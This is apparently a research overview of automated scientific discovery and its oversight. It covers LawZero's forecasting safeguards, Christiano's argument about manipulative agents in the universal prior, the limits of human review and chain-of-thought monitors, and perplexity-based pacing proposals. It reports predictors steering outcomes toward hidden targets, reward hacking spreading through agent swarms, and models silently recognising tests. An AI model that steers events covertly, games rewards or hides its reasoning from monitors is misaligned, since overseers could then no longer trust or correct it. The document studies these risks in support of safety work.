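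Sometimes no forecast can come true, because people act on whatever is published. Suppose the police patrol a street whenever the forecast chance of a burglary is at least 50 percent, and a patrol cuts the chance from 60 to 10 percent. Any forecast of 50 percent or more brings a patrol, which makes the actual chance 10 percent, and any lower forecast leaves it at 60 percent. LawZero's software would then publish the forecast that misses by the least, just below 50 percent, which would keep the police away. Reporting that the chance is 60 percent without a patrol and 10 percent with one would be far more useful.

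Repeated forecasts could also steer events towards a hidden target. In LawZero's example, a counter moves one step right or left at a time, and if a predictor forecasts a chance of moving right between 25 and 75 percent, that becomes the actual chance. The predictor could forecast 75 percent whenever the counter was below 10 and 25 percent whenever it was above. Each forecast would be accurate, yet together they would drive the counter to 10.

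LawZero tries to prevent this by requiring the training process to treat equally probable futures alike. A predictor that respected the mirror symmetry between left and right could not steer the counter to 10 from both sides, because if it pushed right at 5, it would have to push left at −5, towards −10. But it could still steer the counter to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real situation has, and LawZero has not worked this out for realistic cases.

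### Christiano's argument about the universal prior

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of language models from human feedback, described a stranger risk in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016). He argued that some of the programs that Solomonoff induction weights most heavily may contain agents that want to influence the person making the prediction.

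1. A short program can state the laws of a simple universe and run it.
2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings evolve and gain control of their surroundings.
3. They work out that people in other universes use the universal prior to make important decisions.
4. At a place that a short program can easily read, they write out the data those people have seen so far, followed by a false continuation at a crucial moment.

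Such a program could be shorter than the true explanation, which has to specify both the laws of our universe and where in it the data come from. Suppose that the laws of each universe take 300 bits and that locating the right sensor in ours takes another 200, for a total of 500. The other beings can choose a place in theirs that takes only 150 bits to specify. If they spread their efforts over a trillion important data sets, singling out ours takes another 40, for a total of 490. Their program would be 10 bits shorter than the true one and so have 1,024 times its weight. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows which program would really be shorter.

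Bengio and colleagues replied in 2025 that adding a hidden agenda to a theory makes it longer, and that ten extra bits are enough to reduce its prior weight by a factor of 1,024. This is a good answer to the concern that an honest theory could have an agenda attached, but it does not answer Christiano's argument, because the program he describes leaves out the honest theory and may be shorter overall.

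They also gave a much stronger reply, that a system with limited computing power would favour theories that take little computation to use. Running a universe until intelligent life evolves would take far more computation than any real system could devote to one hypothesis, so a practical model-finding system would never compute the program's predictions. The remaining danger is that a very capable system might reason about what such beings would do without having to simulate them.

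The theorem about Solomonoff's predictor offers further protection, because it implies that the manipulators could tell only a few confident lies. If the false program gives a probability of only 0.1 percent to what happens, while the true program was almost certain of it, the false program loses nearly all of its 1,024-fold advantage at once. But the theorem does not determine when the errors will occur, and one lie could be enough if it led people to make a decision they could not reverse.

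LawZero's 2026 paper adds that if a malicious agent really were the best explanation of the data, people could discover this by asking the system for its explanations, and an honest guardrail would predict harm. Asking works if the system can put the explanation into words. In Christiano's case, however, the manipulators' program would also produce the forecasts of harm.

Ruthenis regards agents inside the world model as one of the main ways his plan could fail. He would try to avoid them by using only data about physics or biology. A commenter objected that agents have influenced nearly every observation people have made, partly by choosing what to measure, so removing all trace of them might make the model unreliable.

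### Tests that would favour each side

Virtual laboratories with invented laws, like the ones ARIA built, could show whether research needs learned goals. A test could compare a Scientist AI combined with a simple planner that people can read against an agent trained by rewarding successful discoveries. Both would have the same computing power and number of experiments, and a system could find some of the laws only after building several instruments in the right order. If the Scientist AI and its planner found about as many laws as the agent, Gillen and Barnett's argument would be much weaker. If they succeeded only when the planner also learned from rewards, Bengio would have to choose between usefulness and safety.

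Researchers could use the counter that moves left and right to test for hidden steering. They could train hundreds of predictors from different random starting points and let their forecasts influence the counter. If the predictors' errors pushed it in no consistent direction, this would support LawZero's claim that such training does not create goals. If many predictors pushed it towards the same few positions, and pushed harder as they became more accurate, this would be strong evidence against the claim.

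Bengio and colleagues propose a way to try to refute their theorem's premise. Researchers would group trained predictors by their error and search each group for ones that systematically understate danger. If they found many, R or C would be too large for the theorem to provide much assurance. A search that found none would be weaker evidence, because it might have missed them. It would also help to know whether signals that guide training, such as the size of its adjustments, can identify dangerous predictors, since training could then favour them by accident.

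The separation of claims from facts is easier to test. Researchers could train a copy of a language model on LawZero's labelled data, then ask both the original and the copy about widely repeated falsehoods. The copy should report that many people make the claim but still give it a low probability, whatever the language or wording of the question. This would be evidence that the system is explaining the data rather than imitating people. If the copy's confidence simply followed the number of people who repeated a claim, one of the main parts of the design would have failed.

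A small demonstration would help test Ruthenis's plan. He could compress data from a field he knows little about, such as the metabolism of an unfamiliar bacterium, and give the result to biologists who had not seen the data. If they could read it, correct a planted error and predict the outcome of a new experiment, his central claim would look much more plausible. If the shortest model he could find was as hard to read as a neural network, compression alone would not be enough to make models readable.

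## How people can check and govern automated discoveries

A discovery system can be wrong even if it has no goals of its own, and some correct discoveries are dangerous to publish. Someone therefore has to check its results and decide who may use them. Both jobs get harder as the results become more numerous and more difficult to understand.

### More output than anyone can read

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how much text people would have to supervise if a company ran 10,000 AI researchers at once. If each agent writes 1,000 tokens a second, together they write nearly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people who each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week read an average of about 86 million words a day. If each token counts as a word, the agents write about 10,000 times as much as the people can read.

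Lermen expects the gap to widen, because the world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022. If the number of agents grows at the same rate, the ratio will pass one million by September 2030.

The number of agents is realistic. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search already used about that many, and Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that AI companies will soon have workforces in the hundreds of thousands, most of them AI. The writing speed is more doubtful because it comes from Nvidia's test of one 400-billion-parameter model, and a larger model would probably be slower. Agents may also sit idle while waiting for experiments, and nobody needs to read every token. The table applies these corrections one after another.

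| Assumption | Output compared with what 1,000 people can read |
|---|---|
| Lermen's estimate | 10,000 times |
| Each agent writes 100 tokens a second | 1,000 times |
| Agents also sit idle half the time | 500 times |
| People also need to read only 1 percent of the output | 5 times |

Together the corrections shrink the gap 2,000-fold, but at one doubling every seven months, growth would cancel them in a little over six years. Lermen also assumes a fast reading speed. Someone who checks a proof or a program line by line may manage a tenth of it, which would raise the last figure from 5 to 50. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, people could not keep reading everything for long.

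Reviewers could read a random sample of sessions, which would probably reveal common faults but would usually miss rare ones. Suppose the agents complete 100,000 sessions a day and reviewers read 300 of them. If 1 percent of sessions contain a serious fault, the reviewers have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If only one session contains a serious fault, their chance of seeing it is 0.3 percent.

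An automated monitor could read every session and pass the suspicious ones to human reviewers. But if it wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless sessions, they would receive about 1,000 false alarms a day. Lermen points out that people tend to stop double-checking an automated process after it has been right a few times, and that false alarms also make them complacent.

Many monitors rely on a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. Models do not always do their real reasoning in this text, and some researchers are training models to reason in internal numbers instead of words. An AI that does research could adopt such a method for efficiency and make its successors harder to monitor.

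Checking a discovery takes much less reading than checking everything the agents did to find it. Anthropic's enzyme search, for example, ended in only 19 reports. Journals may still struggle with the number of papers, because systems such as Fars could produce thousands a year, according to Social Science Space (2026). The same source reports that some peer reviews already contain AI-generated text. If a system wrote 5,000 papers a year, and each needed three reviewers for five hours each, the reviewing would occupy about 40 people full time.

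### Ways to check a result

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Any gap in the logic | A theorem that states the wrong thing, or equations that do not fit the world |
| Prediction on withheld data | Overfitting | Leaked data, lucky picks from many attempts, and failures under new conditions |
| Independent replication | Flukes, faulty equipment and fraud at one laboratory | Mistakes that both laboratories make |
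| A readable model | Inconsistent units, redundant terms and absurd predictions at extremes | A sensible-looking theory that is false |

Formal proof gives the most certainty, but people still have to check that the formal theorem says what they intended. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, warns that this often takes an expert. For example, a theorem might state that a cipher is secure for every key that is both longer than 256 bits and shorter than 128. Lean would accept a proof because no such key exists, but the theorem wouldn't show that the cipher is secure for any actual key.

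Withheld data can test any model, including one that nobody can read. The test loses its value if the system tries many models on the same data and reports only the best. Suppose 1,000 worthless models each guess the results of 100 coin tosses. The best will probably get about 66 right, but on the next 100 tosses it will get about 50. A research agent can make this mistake without intending to deceive, because it can try many models quickly. One remedy is for an outsider to keep the test data and allow a single attempt. Forecasts of future events are safer still. WeatherNext's record in the 2026 hurricane season is good evidence because no one could have leaked the path of a storm that had not yet formed.

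Replication protects against chance results only if the experiments are independent. If a false hypothesis has a 5 percent chance of passing one experiment, it has a 0.25 percent chance of passing two independent ones. But if both laboratories analyse their data with the same AI-written program, and a fault in that program produces the false result, the second experiment adds almost no protection and the chance stays near 5 percent.

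Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) worries about this kind of shared error in automated research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Models with the same parameters and training data may make the same mistakes. AISI adds that training removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch. It also says that these may not resemble human mistakes, and that some solutions may depend on arguments people cannot evaluate. The same concerns apply in any field where a reviewer's approval is the main test of a result.

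A readable model lets an expert use knowledge that is not in the data, as when a researcher spotted a redundant coefficient in automodel's heart model. But readability can also make a false theory persuasive. For example, William Farr's simple rule relating cholera to elevation made the theory of foul air more convincing.

These checks work best together. People could read automodel's formula for galaxy masses to see whether it behaves sensibly for very heavy galaxies, and test it against a new survey.

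### Cheating that spreads

In AutoSR and in the enzyme search, one agent did the work and another reviewed it. This scales well but depends on the reviewer staying honest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports experiments in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks.

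This finding undermines the assumption that faults occur independently. If one agent in 10,000 finds a way to fake a good score and the others can read its notes, the fault may soon become common. Sampling would then find it more easily, but perhaps only after it had affected many results. This is a reason to keep the agents that check results separate from those that produce them, and to use tests that neither group can see or change. It also weakens the case for shared memory, even though shared memory saves agents from repeating one another's work.

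### Discoveries that are dangerous in themselves

A correct result can do harm if the wrong people learn of it. The clearest recent examples come from cryptography, the mathematics used to keep messages secret and prove who sent them.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack, which effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

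A key with *n* bits of strength takes about 2ⁿ steps to break. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 cuts the work from about 3 × 10³⁸ steps to about 2 × 10¹⁹. A computer that takes a trillion steps a second would then need seven months to break the key instead of 10¹⁹ years.

Green notes that the HAWK attack is very easy to verify. Anyone with the code can run it in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers keys and signs chosen messages. Claude also sped up an existing attack on a seven-round version of AES-128, a widely used cipher whose full version has ten rounds. That result is much harder to check because the improved attack is still too slow to run.

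eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* describes the immediate security risk as minimal, since neither result affected a system in use. Publishing was therefore the right choice. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026), before anyone had come to depend on it.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are different because they affect cryptography that protects the internet now. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say that each found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the new US post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography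 research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) also reports no sign of an imminent collapse.

The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, before the companies' statement, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to switch to the new standards faster. The US also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

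The companies told the public much less, withholding their methods, the names of the algorithms, and the exact dates of their discoveries. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks, and are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

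According to the theory of search, even the name of the scheme would help an attacker. If 20 widely used schemes were equally likely to have the weakness, naming the right one would supply 4.3 bits of information and make the search 20 times shorter. Attackers did learn from the announcement that there is a weakness to find, but without the announcement, few organisations would have hurried to replace cryptography that seemed to work.

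Secrecy also harms science because independent cryptographers cannot test the attacks, look for errors or find related weaknesses. For now, the public has to rely on two companies and the government agencies they or their partners briefed. That is reasonable for a few months while defenders replace their systems, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement, especially for countries and companies that nobody briefed.

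### Perplexity as a speed limit

Governing discoveries one at a time works only if someone notices which ones are dangerous. Another approach is to limit the systems that make discoveries, which requires measuring how capable a system is.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible to control if it were far beyond human understanding.

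They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had proposed it a week earlier, along with other measures. Developers would not cross a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance by finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

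That uncertainty is the best argument for a general measure. A test for dangerous chemistry can detect only dangerous chemistry, while a fall in prediction error may be a sign of abilities that nobody thought to test for. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power would not account for.

Kaplan replied on 4 December that a limit on perplexity has several drawbacks, including that it would ignore gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives the figures Kaplan used, and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) adds that o3's loss was about the same as GPT-4o's.

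| OpenAI model | Prediction loss before reinforcement learning | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan also argues that companies could easily change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. If regulators limited only text prediction, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unwanted behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

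*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simple example of how a company could game such a limit. A model that never writes the letter Z gives a probability of zero to any text that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, so they would have to read the training code and data and try to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

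Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 300 bits on the same 100-word passage. If one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses are 2.3 and 1.5 bits per token and their perplexities are about 5 and 2.8, even though they predict the passage equally well. Measuring loss per character on a shared test set easily fixes this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could produce such a test set.

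It is harder to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies' models, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, because companies would move their effort to whatever the limit did not cover.

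Progress in algorithms would also build up unused. Lermen cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance every eight months. If research on algorithms continued under a one-year limit, a company that then broke the limit could immediately get 2.8 times as much from the same computers. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because a delay gives people time to prepare, but they would also restrict research into better training algorithms.

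Text perplexity also can't measure a program that searches for formulas, however good its physics becomes. Conversely, a limit on prediction error could restrict Bengio's Scientist AI, which he intends to be safer than an agent. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are better measures of danger. Perplexity is useful as an early warning alongside them, but it would be a weak limit by itself.

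In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Companies could use the rest for safety research or for serving customers. The definition of capability work deliberately includes doubtful cases, because companies would otherwise relabel their projects to avoid the limit. It treats activities that need little computation as negligible, so the limit might not cover a brilliant idea that took little computation to test.

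### Company thresholds and bills in Congress

AI companies already have internal rules that tie safeguards to what a model can do. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in September. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but initially restrict its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

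Anthropic also has a threshold for research ability, which applies if AI has greatly accelerated the company's progress or if the company expects it to. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

A threshold that depends on expectations lets a company act before a dangerous system exists. But the company makes the judgement itself, and it has commercial reasons to judge favourably. METR found that the company's risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

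Three proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none had become law by 4 December.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
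| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions that harm others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Approval before release would protect customers, but a company can use a model for research before it is approved. Anthropic and OpenAI found the December weaknesses with unreleased models, and a company could also use an unreleased model to design its successor. The SAFE AI Act addresses this more directly, since evaluators inside a company could see how the company uses its models.

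However, most of that draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If AI computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about sixfold in that time. A rule based on a fixed level of computation or perplexity could be out of date before it took effect, so the regulator would need the power to revise it quickly.

### How tight the limits should be

The case for tighter limits is that research on more capable AI may speed up more than research on controlling it. Lermen argues that AI systems improve quickly at code and mathematics because a computer can score their work, while nobody has a comparable score for honesty or willingness to accept correction. Tests of behaviour are also becoming less useful, because models can recognise a test without saying so. In one set of tests, Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in about 1 percent of cases, but signals inside the model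 indicated that it had recognised the test in 29 percent.

Lermen calculates that effective computing power doubles every 3.7 months, based on computing power doubling every seven months and algorithmic efficiency doubling every eight. That is about ninefold growth in a year, before counting any further acceleration from AI researchers. If a system became able to resist correction during that year, people might be unable to change the rules afterwards.

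The opposing argument is that delaying discoveries also delays their benefits. If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, a one-year delay means 10,000 more deaths. In cryptography, finding weaknesses early also helps defenders. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. This is a strong argument for testing existing models thoroughly, but a weaker one for building more powerful models, because a company that builds them also creates something for adversaries to steal.

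Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on who takes part and what they do with the time. Suppose a disaster would do as much harm as losing 1,000 years of AI's benefits. A one-year pause would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. The reduction might be far larger if all the leading companies took part and used the year to develop better monitors, but there might be none if only the most careful company stopped. Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that a slower, smoother path could even prove faster.

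Limiting the most capable general models would also slow science less than halting automated discovery would, because scientists can still get more out of the models they already have. In Anthropic's protein campaign, giving Mythos Preview a separate session for each target raised the success rate about twice as much as switching from Opus 4.8 to Mythos Preview did, and it required no advance in AI.
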